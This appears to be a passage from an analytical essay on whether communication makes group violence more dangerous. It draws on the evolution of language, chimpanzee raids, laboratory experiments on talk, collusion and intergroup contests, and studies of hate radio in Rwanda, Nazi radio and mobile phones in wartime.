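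Direct evidence about fighting is much weaker. About 5% of skulls show injuries in both *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, and it is hard to tell whether an enemy or a hunting accident caused them.

Wrangham uses the date when humans became tamer to argue against a rival explanation, that better weapons made bullies easy to kill. People were already making sophisticated spears 400,000 years ago, and the first known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old, so no new weapon appeared at the right time. The timing of language can't be checked in the same way, because speech doesn't fossilize. Wrangham instead dates tameness from bones and genes, and infers that language must have been good enough by then.

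Wrangham acknowledges that other researchers think tameness came before language and made it possible, since animals that tolerate each other have more opportunity to communicate. In that case, plotting could not have started self-domestication. He also knows of no explanation for why the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* would have developed better language than the Neanderthals, whose skeletons show no sign of self-domestication.

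Humans could also have become tame because bigger brains brought more self-control, or because women preferred gentler men. Wrangham replies that a man who can take food and mates by force has little reason to care what others prefer unless they can kill him. This reply is weakened by his own description of bonobos as a self-domesticated ape, perhaps because females band together against aggressive males, which they do without language. The claim that bonobos are the gentler species is also in doubt, since *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026) finds that chimpanzees and bonobos differ mainly in whom they attack. If that result holds up, Wrangham can no longer use bonobos, his best-studied example of self-domestication in a wild animal.

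### Language as a way to act together

In Wrangham's theory, language must have evolved for some other reason before anyone used it to plot. David-Barrett and Dunbar (2016), in *Language as a coordination tool evolves slowly*, propose that it originally served to coordinate large groups, for example in foraging or in defence against predators and raiders. Speech requires a larger brain and changes to breathing that raise the risk of death. An individual could avoid these burdens by communicating badly and letting the others keep the group together, which creates a collective action problem.

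They test the idea with a simulation of ten agents, each linked to four others. Every agent starts out facing a random compass direction. Agents meet in pairs, and each turns halfway towards the direction it hears from the other, but it mishears by some number of degrees, ε. After about 40 exchanges per agent, each receives a score:

score = −(the group's average disagreement) − α × (the agent's own distance from the others) − β × (180 − ε)

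The last term penalizes accurate hearing. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, an agent that cuts its error by 10 degrees loses one point. Its net score rises if this reduces the group's disagreement and its own distance from the others by more than one degree in total. In each generation, a slightly altered copy of the highest scorer replaces the lowest scorer.

When the burden of communicating accurately is high relative to the harm of being out of step with others, freeloading spreads and communication quickly collapses. When the burden is low enough, accuracy improves, but slowly at first, because there is little benefit in communicating much better than everyone else. Better communication then allows larger groups to coordinate.

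The simulation shows that language could have evolved in this way, but not that it did. Its agents never lie, so it leaves out the problem Crawford and Sobel analysed, in which a speaker wants the listener to be slightly wrong. The score also does not depend on what the group does once everyone faces the same way, and a group that can gather to repel raiders can presumably also gather to raid others.

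### Knowledge passed between people

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks the main source of human power is what people learn from one another. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) call a population that shares ideas a collective brain. Each generation learns what the last one knew and adds a little, so the population's knowledge accumulates. They argue that our ancestors' brains grew over two million years mainly for learning from others and teaching them, and much less for solving problems alone.

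Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* recounts Henrich's examples of European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia, who often failed to find food or make suitable clothes in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers had human brains and could talk to each other, but nobody had taught them the local methods. Henrich also cites studies finding that Pacific islands with larger populations had more sophisticated fishing tools.

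A larger and better connected population usually invents faster, and its inventions include weapons. A hunter who could not have invented the bow or arrow poison by himself can use them to kill a much stronger man. But Henrich and Muthukrishna report that groups in which everyone is connected to everyone else can settle too early on a mediocre solution and stop exploring better ones.

Henrich argues, partly from comparisons with apes, that individual brainpower is not what sets humans apart. Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016), an overview of his book *The Secret of Our Success*, describes a study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. In tests of the physical world, such as tracking objects, judging quantities and using simple tools, children and chimpanzees both solved 68% of the problems, according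 to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Orangutans solved 59%. In social tests, such as interpreting gestures and copying a demonstrated solution, the children solved 74% and both kinds of ape solved 33%.

The children had already been speaking for about a year, so their advantage may come partly from language. Two-year-olds are also far from fully grown. An adult would easily beat a chimpanzee on the physical tests too, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of that later improvement comes from teaching and how much from a maturing brain.

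Henrich also points to tests in which chimpanzees beat adult humans. Collins (2016), in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, mentions one in which a trained chimpanzee often remembers the order of digits flashed briefly on a screen better than people do. Another is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each does best by being unpredictable. Chimpanzees are faster than people to reach the strategy that game theory recommends. This may have more to do with practice than brainpower. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* notes that young chimpanzees keep practising competition, while children of the same age turn to cooperation with the help of speech.

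### Killing without words

Chimpanzees have no language, yet they regularly kill in groups. Wilson and Glowacki draw on more than 426 years of combined observation at different sites, during which researchers recorded 99 killings, 62 of them between communities. The attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. On a border patrol, males are unusually quiet and stop often to look and listen. If they find a lone stranger, some pin him down while others bite and beat him.

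They need almost no communication for this, because any outsider can be the target. Each male can see how many companions he has and that the stranger is alone, and at those odds joining in carries little risk. Human raids can be nearly as simple. Hunter-gatherer raiders often hide near a settlement before dawn, attack the first person or two who come out, and run.

Experiments on captive chimpanzees also suggest that they can coordinate in a stag hunt without announcing their intentions. *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* describes tests in which one chimpanzee leaves a small, safe reward, goes to a larger one that takes two chimpanzees to obtain, and waits. If the partner is slow to follow, the leader may clap or bang on the cage. Because the leader has already given up the safe reward, its move is more convincing than a promise would be.

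Raiding also benefits the attacking group. The Ngogo chimpanzee community in Uganda killed 13 chimpanzees from outside it over ten years and enlarged its territory by 22%. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that the community's females had more births and lost fewer infants afterward.

Chimpanzees can even turn on former companions. Sandel, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, report that the Ngogo community later split in two. The division began to show in 2015 and was permanent by 2018. The violence since then has killed at least 24 chimpanzees, including seven adult males, according to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026). The dead include Morton, whom members of the Western group killed in 2024.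 Dunn (2026), in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*, notes that Morton had once been friends with Garrison, a male of that group. The case mostly fits Wrangham's theory, since the victims had become outsiders by the time the killing began. But it also means that former companions can become enemies without anyone using language to turn others against them.

Argentine ant colonies fight each other in battles as large as the Somme, although Hobbes thought ants lived peaceably because they lacked the art of words. He may have been right about life inside a colony. Ants recognise nest-mates by smell and recruit one another with chemical trails, so fighting in huge numbers requires little more than a reliable way to tell friend from foe.

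Language adds flexibility to collective violence. Wilson and Glowacki mention elaborate ambushes and feasts to which people invite their rivals in order to kill them. Language also lets people pass on memories of old wrongs, which keeps feuds going, and form alliances with people they have never met.

Language also gives enemies a way to stop fighting. Encounters between chimpanzee communities are almost always hostile, whereas human groups can trade, arrange marriages and discover that they have relatives in common. In the Andaman Islands, groups whose dialects were close enough to understand each other had customs for making peace, but groups that could not understand each other were implacably hostile. Shared language may not fully explain the difference, since the groups that made peace also shared customs.

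Hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees die in fighting between groups at similar rates. Wilson and Glowacki cite a median of 164.5 deaths a year per 100,000 hunter-gatherers, and between 69 and 287 per 100,000 chimpanzees. The human figure comes from only 12 societies, whose rates range from zero to 1,000. If it is roughly right, neither language nor weapons made small human societies much deadlier per head than chimpanzee communities. But similar rates could also hide large effects that cancel out, if ambushes and feuds added deaths while trade and peacemaking prevented others.

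### One species, many changes

Wilson and Glowacki identify four major differences between human and chimpanzee fighting: weapons, the rewards warriors receive, societies with several overlapping levels, and language. The species also differ in brain size and social tolerance. With so many differences, comparing the two species isn't enough to determine how much each difference contributes to the violence.

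Knowing the order in which these traits appeared would help, but researchers can date skulls and spears much more easily than speech. The traits may also have reinforced one another. Henrich thinks language began with a few gestures and grew with the rest of culture, making it "endogenous to the process". As culture grew, better language became more useful, which in turn helped more culture spread. Wrangham describes a similar loop between language and tameness. If so, there may be no clear answer to how much of the danger comes from language alone, because no human population ever had the other traits without it.

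Evolutionary evidence can more easily show that collective violence does not require language than that language makes a species more dangerous. One well-observed chimpanzee raid is enough to prove that animals can kill in groups without language. Showing that language adds to the danger would require something like a second human lineage with the same brains, tools and social tolerance but no speech. Neanderthals come closest, but nobody knows how well they spoke. Extending conclusions about human evolution to AI agents therefore means generalising from one species.

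## Laboratory experiments in which people can or cannot talk

Experimenters can seat people in separate cubicles and let only some of them talk. If they choose at random who may talk, the two groups should be about equally intelligent, so a large enough difference in what they do must come from the talking. This is a fair test of the sceptic's idea that communication only reveals an intelligence that is dangerous anyway. But the experiments don't vary intelligence, so they can't show whether talking matters more than intelligence.

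### Promises between strangers

People cooperate far more in a prisoner's dilemma after talking, although game theory predicts that non-binding talk will have no effect when the game is played only once. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results from experiments on games of this kind and found an average effect of d = 1.01. Here d is the difference between average cooperation with and without talking, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a d of 1.01 means that the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't.

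The effect size (d) was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. An effect of 0.46 would put the average person who exchanged messages ahead of about 68% of those who could not communicate. Communication also made more difference in larger groups. Most of the experiments on rival groups and price-fixing use typed chat, so they may understate the effect of letting the same people talk face to face.

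He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to find out why talking increases cooperation. They paired strangers at the University of Amsterdam to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 8 each and two defectors got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 12 and the other got nothing.

| What the pair did before choosing | Share who cooperated |
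|---|---|
| Nothing (they met only afterwards) | 21% |
| Looked at each other in silence for ten seconds | 24% |
| Talked for two minutes, without making promises | 43% |
| Talked for two minutes about anything | 77% |

Seeing the other person made no detectable difference. Preventing the silent pairs from communicating was harder than expected. Eight pairs used signs, such as forming an X with their hands, because X was the label for cooperating. Three pairs swapped identity cards, so that each person held something the other would want back. The analysis excluded these pairs.

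A promise might work because the speaker dislikes breaking it, or because it persuades the listener to trust the speaker. To separate the two, He and colleagues asked everyone how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. People who had talked freely cooperated more than equally confident people in the other three versions. If they had cooperated only as often as those people, their rate would have been 62.4% instead of 77%. The difference of 14.6 points, about a quarter of the total rise of 56 points, therefore seems to come from reluctance to break a promise, and the rest from people deciding that their partner was cooperative. This calculation assumes that confidence leads to cooperation, but some participants may have chosen first and then reported a belief that justified the choice.

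Participants' confidence was often well placed. After free conversation, their average estimate of the chance that a partner would cooperate was 37 percentage points higher for partners who did cooperate than for partners who defected. After a silent meeting, the gap was under two points. Promises were a good guide, since 54 of the 61 people who made one cooperated, compared with three of the 13 who made none. But anyone who can promise convincingly and then defect can also earn 12 from a partner's trust.

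### Cooperation at other people's expense

Firms that fix prices also cooperate in a dilemma, at their customers' expense. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had 168 students play firms selling an identical product to 300 simulated customers. Production cost nothing, and the customers always bought from the cheapest firm, paying up to 100. Most groups played the first half of the experiment in silence, then could chat by text for a minute before each round of the second half.

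| Number of firms | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices were higher in all 24 markets when firms could talk. Groups of four firms gained the most from talking, probably because two firms could already keep prices fairly high without it, while eight struggled to maintain an agreement even with it.

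Theory gives a rough idea of when these firms should have been able to collude. Each half lasted at least 20 rounds, after which there was always a 5/6 chance of another round, so a firm could then expect six rounds, counting the current one. If n firms charge the same price, each earns 1/n of the market's revenue per round, or 6/n of one round's revenue over the six. A firm that slightly undercuts the others earns a whole round's revenue once and, if they retaliate, nothing afterwards. Sharing the market is therefore worthwhile with up to six firms but not with eight, whether or not they talk. In the experiment, four silent firms failed to collude although, by this calculation, sharing was worthwhile, and eight talking firms kept prices at 55 although each would have earned more by undercutting.

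Closing the channel later did not undo the effect. Fonseca and Normann let six further groups of four firms talk in the first half and silenced them in the second. Their average price after the channel closed was 67.0, against 6.0 for groups of four that had not yet talked. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because groups that played both halves in silence averaged 2.8 and then 5.7. The silenced groups' prices did drift down, and with only six groups on each side the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, an authority that cuts off communication after the members have agreed on a plan may be too late to stop it.

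The effects of communication are hard to measure in studies of real cartels, because these cover only firms that chose to form a cartel and got caught. Firms that collude well without talking may never appear in the records. Fonseca and Normann avoided this problem by deciding who could talk, and they could also read every message.

Explicit talk seems to raise prices more than indirect talk does. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, another experiment, found that firms facing sanctions talked less openly about fixing prices, and that average prices were lower when the talk was less explicit. A summary of related work from the Berlin School of Economics reports that explicit communication led firms to raise prices jointly, while indirect communication did not. A rule against price-fixing talk may therefore help keep prices down even if firms keep talking, as long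 as it makes them hint instead of speaking openly.

### Two groups fighting over a prize

The experiments closest to war set one group against another, and two of them varied who could talk to whom. Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012), in *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, found that groups spent more on conflict when members could talk only among themselves than when nobody could talk. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012), in *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, also found that talk within groups made competition more aggressive and left everyone with less money.

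In the contest Cason and colleagues used, two groups of three compete for 30 rounds. Each round, every player receives 60 francs, an experimental currency, worth $2 in all. Players decide how many francs to contribute to their group and keep the rest. A group's effort equals its members' smallest contribution, as in a team where one careless person can ruin the others' work. If group A's effort is a and group B's is b, A wins with probability a/(a + b). Each member of the winning group gets 60 francs, and nobody gets a contribution back.

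Suppose all six players contribute 8. Each group wins half the time, so a player wins 30 francs on average, spends 8 and comes out 22 ahead. If everyone in group A now contributes 14, A's chance of winning rises to 14/22, or about 64%. Its members then come out 24 ahead on average, and B's members only 14. If B responds and every player ends up contributing 15, the groups again have even chances and everyone comes out 15 ahead. If nobody had contributed, everyone would have come out 30 ahead, because contributions affect who gets the prize but don't increase it.

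A player in a silent group can't start this escalation alone. If she contributes 14 and her teammates contribute 8, the group's effort is still 8 and she has wasted 6 francs. Any common level from 0 to 15, including peaceful ones, can therefore be stable. A group that can talk can agree to move up together, so it behaves more like a single player. Its best response to a rival effort of b is √(60b) − b, and two such groups should settle at 15 each.

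Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015), in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, added contests in which only one group could chat. Each version had eight pairs of groups.

| Who could chat within their group | Average group effort | Average gain per player, in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| Both groups | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| One group only: the talkers | 13.6 | 22.7 |
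| One group only: the silent group | 8.9 | 12.0 |

When both groups could chat, players gained about half as much as when neither could, and their effort exceeded the predicted 15. The content of the messages may partly explain this, since those urging the group to try to win tended to accompany higher contributions. The contests don't show how much of the effect comes from the group identity that chatting creates and how much from the ability to agree on a number.

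When only one group could chat, it contributed more and wasted less on mismatched contributions. One of its members wrote, "i bet we'd be dumb like them if we couldn't talk". Compared with groups in a contest where neither side could talk, the talkers' gain was small enough to be chance, but the silent group's loss was too large for that. A group can therefore end up worse off because its rival becomes able to talk, even though its own abilities and behaviour stay much the same.

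In a further version, groups of three played ten rounds in silence and then voted on whether to open their own chat channel for the next ten, which required a unanimous vote. Of the 72 players, 65 voted in favour, and 17 of the 24 groups got a channel. In a second vote, before the last ten rounds, 68 players voted in favour and 20 groups got a channel. Contests between groups that had voted to open their channels were about as wasteful as those in which the experimenters had opened them.

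The votes may have been sensible. Talking gives a group an advantage over a silent rival and lets it keep up with a rival that talks. Both groups would do better if neither talked, but neither could control the other's vote, so the choice of whether to communicate was a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Cason and colleagues doubt that strategy alone explains such lopsided votes. People may also like to chat, especially during an hour or more of entering numbers into a computer.

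Talk within a group can also lead it to stop fighting. *The Effects of Intra-Group Communication on Intergroup Cooperation* (Bornstein, 1999) describes a repeated game in which members of two teams choose whether to contribute to a fight that leaves both teams worse off. Without talk, people gradually learned that contributing was not in their own interest, and the conflict slowly lessened. Talk within the teams helped members act together and raised contributions overall. In later rounds, however, contributions sometimes disappeared, which benefited both teams, and sometimes everyone contributed, which brought the conflict to its maximum.

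### When the rivals can talk to each other

Communication between groups usually had the opposite effect from communication within them. Cason and colleagues found that it made competition less destructive and raised payoffs. When Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori allowed open talk both within and between groups, the groups spent less on conflict than in silent contests and avoided fighting by taking turns to win. In the contest with the 60-franc prize, for example, one group could contribute a single franc and the other nothing, then swap roles in the next round. Each player would come out 29.5 francs ahead on average, nearly as much as if nobody contributed. This arrangement requires trust, because the group that is supposed to lose can break the agreement by secretly contributing.

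In real conflicts, leaders often do the talking. Heine and Riedl (2026), in *Let's (not) escalate this!*, compared contests with and without leaders, using 360 participants in groups of four. A group's effort was the sum of its members' contributions. Each player had 120 tokens, and a win was worth 480 tokens per member. By the standard calculation, each group should have spent 120 tokens in total, but groups, including those without leaders or any talk, spent almost three times that on average.

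A leader contributed first, in view of the followers, who tended to contribute more when the leader did. In some versions, rival leaders could also chat privately for 45 seconds before each round. These chats reduced spending when leaders only set an example. Spending in those contests was lower than in all the other versions with leaders, though not detectably lower than in groups with no leader.

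The chat did not reduce spending when the winning leader received the whole prize and decided how to divide it. Most of these leaders shared it fairly equally, but they tended to give less to followers who had contributed less. Heine and Riedl report that these leaders also proposed low spending to each other less often than leaders who could only set an example. A direct line between two governments may therefore achieve little if the people using it control who profits from victory.

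Friendliness between the leaders did not guarantee peace either. Leaders contributed less after discussing low contributions, but among those who only set an example, small talk and attempts at emotional bonding were associated with higher contributions. Heine and Riedl treat this part of their analysis as exploratory, and leaders may have sent these friendly messages because they had nothing useful to agree on.

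### Leaders who call an attack self-defence

An attacking leader has to get followers to make sacrifices for a fight they could avoid. Snijder, Gross and De Dreu (2025), in *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict*, examined war manifestos from 1508 to 1941, the public documents in which states justified going to war. They defined the attacker as the state that first used military force, and could classify 237 manifestos. Defenders claimed self-defence in 81% of their manifestos, and attackers did so in 64% of theirs. Some of those attackers may have sincerely felt threatened, so their claims were not necessarily all lies.

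The team then gave 252 people in Britain short excerpts from leaders' speeches at the start of wars, with names, places and dates removed. Half came from attackers and half from defenders. Participants earned 30 pence for each one they identified correctly. They recognised 69% of the defenders but only 46% of the attackers, which is slightly worse than guessing. Their support depended on which side they thought the speaker was on, and hardly at all on his actual side. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, recognised only 22% of the attackers.

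To test whether false claims of defence make conflict worse, Snijder and colleagues set up a contest between two groups, each with a leader and two followers. Each follower had 20 points to keep or spend on the conflict. If the attacking followers spent more in total than the defending ones, they took whatever the defenders had kept. Otherwise, all followers kept their remaining points. The winning leader took the losing leader's points. Groups switched between attack and defence over the rounds, and followers learned their role only from their leader.

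When leaders had to tell the truth, attackers spent less than defenders and more often spent nothing, and the defence held in 75% of rounds. When leaders were free to lie, attacking leaders claimed to be defending 39% of the time, while defending leaders claimed to be attacking 13% of the time. Followers whose leader falsely claimed self-defence spent about 3.6 points more, and their group won more often. Only attacking leaders earned more when lying was allowed, and participants' total earnings fell by about 11%. Conflict spending rose over the rounds when leaders could lie and fell when they had to be honest.

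Groups attacked and defended equally often, so these percentages imply that about 31% of claims to be defending were false. With most claims true, the followers who believed them were not being especially gullible. A defender who wrongly ignores the call could lose everything she has kept, while an attacker who wrongly believes it loses only what she spends. *The Evolutionary Psychology of War* had already argued, from the same imbalance in potential losses, that people should be fairly easy to convince that an attack is defensive.

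Followers in the experiment had no newspaper, opposition or returning soldiers to contradict their leader. They could not vote a leader out, and they would have found it very hard to discover that they had been misled. Snijder and colleagues compare this to an autocracy, or to the first days of a conflict. They also point to the American public's support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which fell sharply after independent reporting disproved the claims about weapons of mass destruction. If they are right, information from sources the leader doesn't control could undo some of the harm done by the leader's messages.

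### Students, small stakes and invented sides

Most of the people in these contests and markets were students playing for small sums. The contest at Purdue University in Indiana paid about $21 on average, the pricing experiment at the University of Exeter about £14, and the contests between groups with leaders about €12. Nobody was hurt, and the rival groups existed only because a computer had created them. It is hard to say which way these conditions bias the results. Real enemies have grievances that a 45-second chat won't settle, but they also stand to lose much more than a few dollars by fighting.

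The direction of an effect is more likely than its size to hold outside the laboratory. Fonseca and Normann say this about their own results, warning that the number of firms that gains most from talking could differ in other markets. Random assignment shows that talk caused the higher prices in their experiment, but the experiment doesn't measure how much talk would raise prices in a real market such as cement.

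Few researchers have checked how well such games predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, reviewed 135 papers on cooperation, 102 of them experimental. They list communication among nine factors that influence whether people cooperate. They note that researchers have rarely run dilemma experiments in real commons, which are resources a community manages together, such as a village pasture.

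Some experiments use real social groups instead of invented ones. *Identity, Communication, and Conflict* (Chowdhury, Dimova and Fromell, 2023) reports contests in the UK involving British and immigrant participants. Telling players about their rival's background had no significant effect on the average level of conflict, and neither did letting them send the rival a personal characteristic they chose, but both changed how the conflict developed over time. These contests were between two individuals, and sending a personal characteristic is a much more limited form of communication than being able to propose taking turns.

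## Radio, telephones and social media as historical tests

Researchers can't randomly assign who may communicate during a real war, but new communication technology often reaches one village before the next for reasons unrelated to politics, as when a hill blocks a radio signal. The people on either side of the hill are about equally intelligent and live under the same government. If those who can hear a station behave differently from those who can't, the broadcasts are a likely cause. The stakes are also much higher than in laboratory games played for a few dollars.

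Comparisons between places with and without coverage miss anything that affects every place alike. If a broadcast persuaded a few generals in the capital and they sent troops everywhere, villages with and without reception would suffer equally and the comparison would show no effect. These comparisons also measure only the combined effect of a technology's different uses. A phone mast, for example, carries rebels' orders, farmers' questions about prices and tips to the police.

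### A radio station in the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994, after the assassination of Rwanda's president, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and organised a genocide. By July at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority were dead. The killers included soldiers, local militias and many ordinary civilians. The country's most popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to exterminate them and made clear that the government would not punish the killers.

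Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. He used transmitter data and a digital map of the terrain to calculate what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive the station. Because its founders may have put their transmitters where they expected support, he compared villages only within the same commune, a local administrative district, and adjusted for their altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether hills happened to block the signal. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted.

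By his estimate, a village with complete reception would have had 62 to 69% more participants than a similar village with none. Complete reception was rare, and a more typical difference in reception between villages raised participation by 12 to 13%. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, so the content of the broadcasts seems to have mattered more than access to a radio.

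RTLM also seems to have increased killing in places that could not hear it. Militia violence in a village was higher when more people within ten kilometres had reception, but reception further away made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, 10% of the total, and 29% of militia violence to the station. Most of the effect on militia violence came from reception in neighbouring villages. In interviews, some killers described militiamen driving in from the surrounding area to lead the bigger attacks. The broadcasts may have won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

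More than half of the 51,000 were civilians outside the militias, and the statistical evidence for this group is weaker. The calculation also assumes that the organisers would not have found a substitute if the station had stopped broadcasting. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM's signal. American officials estimated that jamming it would cost about $4 million and decided against it.

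The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the common belief that hate radio drove the genocide. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports his survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, sampled at random in 15 prisons. None named the radio as their most important reason for taking part, though 15% said yes when he asked directly whether it had led them to take part. Most said they had joined after someone approached them face to face, usually an official, another local leader or a group of violent men. The prisoners may not have told the truth, but the radio would have been an easy excuse, and few of them used it.

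Straus also found that most of the killing took place in April, while the most extreme broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. However, the record is thin, as only four of the 34 broadcasts with transcripts definitely come from April.

The survey and the village comparison conflict less than they seem to. If RTLM prompts a militia leader to recruit a man from the next village, that man can truthfully say that the radio played no part in his decision. Straus found that perpetrators who said radio had incited them committed more violence than the others and were more likely to have led attacks, although the most violent men may have been the keenest listeners. He accepts that the station had "marginal and conditional effects", and *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) repeats that judgment.

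Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that radio reception in a village doesn't show who was listening. Rwandans heard the radio in bars, at work and in other people's houses. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. According to the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, yet by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of the population had reception.

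Danning then tested whether knowing a village's radio reception helps predict its violence. Given two villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's model identified the one with more participants 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% of the time without it.

This test is less damaging than it sounds, because the effect of a cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence can easily be hidden by much larger differences between villages. Random errors in measuring who was listening would also usually make the station's estimated effect too small. Danning makes a better point when he argues that the errors may not be random, since the terrain influenced where people lived and worked as well as where the signal reached. He wrote the article while working for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, he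 accepts that some broadcasts helped killers find their victims, but doubts that the station turned ordinary people into killers.

The newest comparison contradicts parts of both earlier accounts. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) used new data on RTLM's coverage and what they consider more accurate measures of participation. They found no significant link between coverage and the number of people who took part. But violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, perhaps because the broadcasts helped bring together the first group of killers. Straus had found no clear match between coverage and early violence, but he had to guess at the coverage using four hypothetical maps. Sources also disagree about which transmitter was stronger. Yanagizawa-Drott's data indicate the one on Mount Muhe in the northwest, while a Rwandan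 technician testified at the international tribunal that it was the one in Kigali, the capital.

### German radio before and after Hitler took control

The political content of German radio changed twice in five years, so researchers can separate the effect of the message from that of the medium. Before 1929, stations broadcast mainly music, lectures and cultural programmes. The elected government then introduced political news that favoured itself, and denied airtime to the Nazis and Communists. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could still compete, and took control of the stations.

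Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with better and worse radio access over five elections. They estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of the actual 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933, instead of 43.9%. By these estimates, radio lowered the Nazi vote by about four percentage points when their opponents controlled it and raised it by about three when the Nazis did.

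Three points is about a quarter of the Nazis' gain since the previous November. Besides using radio, they arrested Communist leaders, attacked their rivals' meetings and restricted the press during that campaign. By March 1933 they had controlled radio for only a few weeks.

After the Nazis had consolidated their power, the effect of their radio broadcasts depended on how anti-Semitic an area had historically been. Adena and colleagues measured this history partly by whether local people had attacked Jews during the Black Death, almost six centuries earlier. In places with a long history of anti-Semitism, the broadcasts increased the number of Jews deported to concentration camps, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. They also increased the number of anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The broadcasts reduced both deportations and letters in places where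 anti-Semitism had historically been low.

That reversal suggests that the broadcasts did more than coordinate people who already agreed. Merely learning that they could denounce a neighbour without punishment might leave tolerant listeners unmoved, but it shouldn't make them less willing to denounce anyone. At least some listeners must have changed their minds, in one direction or the other. Danning's objection is also weaker here, because Adena and colleagues could check their signal estimates against local records of radio subscriptions.

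Broadcasts can also inflame people they were not meant for. Danning mentions a study of Croatian villages within range of Serbian radio, which found more support for extreme nationalist parties where reception was better. Radio can reduce hostility too. In later experiments, Rwandans who had been within reach of the post-genocide government's broadcasts showed more trust in members of another ethnic group.

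### Why phones can help rebels in one war and their enemies in another

Radio lets a few people address many, whereas mobile phones let people plan privately at a distance. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into squares 55 kilometres wide and compared maps of phone coverage with records of organised violence. Many of the squares had never had landlines. Violence was more likely in squares with coverage.

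They suggest that phones help rebels with two problems. Attacking a stronger army may require several distant groups to move at the same time, which is difficult without a quick way to adjust the plan. Rebels also face a collective action problem, since each would rather let others take the risks. A leader with a phone can keep in touch with scattered fighters and check that they are doing their part.

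Phone companies may have considered the fighting when choosing where to build, so Pierskalla and Hollenbach also tried other methods. In one, they used the quality of a country's phone regulation to predict its coverage, and in another they followed the same squares over three years. Both methods also linked coverage to more violence.

A more awkward possibility is that phones increase the reporting of violence, since journalists are more likely to hear about an attack if a witness can call them. Nils Weidmann raised this objection in 2016 after comparing news reports with military records from Afghanistan. Hollenbach and Pierskalla disputed it in a 2017 re-analysis. Bailard (2015) compared ethnic groups instead of squares and also linked phones to violence, but found only mixed support for her two explanations of the link.

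In Iraq, by contrast, better mobile communications reduced insurgent violence, according to the 2012 working-paper version of Shapiro and Weidmann's *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015). The study combined data on the growth of the country's mobile network between 2004 and 2009 with records of violence.

Iraqi insurgents could use phones to coordinate attacks and set off bombs, but their enemies might intercept any call they made. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose* notes that intercepted calls played a key role in leading American forces to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaida in Iraq. Phones also gave civilians an easy way to inform on insurgents.

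*Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence* examines a telephone hotline that British forces ran around the southern city of Basra. Insurgents tried to drown out informers with false calls, and on some days the hotline received about 1,200 of these for every five genuine tips. Although the insurgents sent far more messages, the few genuine tips reached the right listener and seem to have reduced some kinds of violence.

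The African and Iraqi results can both be right. The United States and its Iraqi allies had the equipment to intercept calls and the troops to act on tips. Pierskalla and Hollenbach doubt that most African governments could easily do the same. The two studies also measure different things. The African study measures whether organised violence occurs in a place at all, while the Iraqi study covers a war already under way. Phones could help a rebellion start and still be a liability once it faces an army that can intercept its calls.

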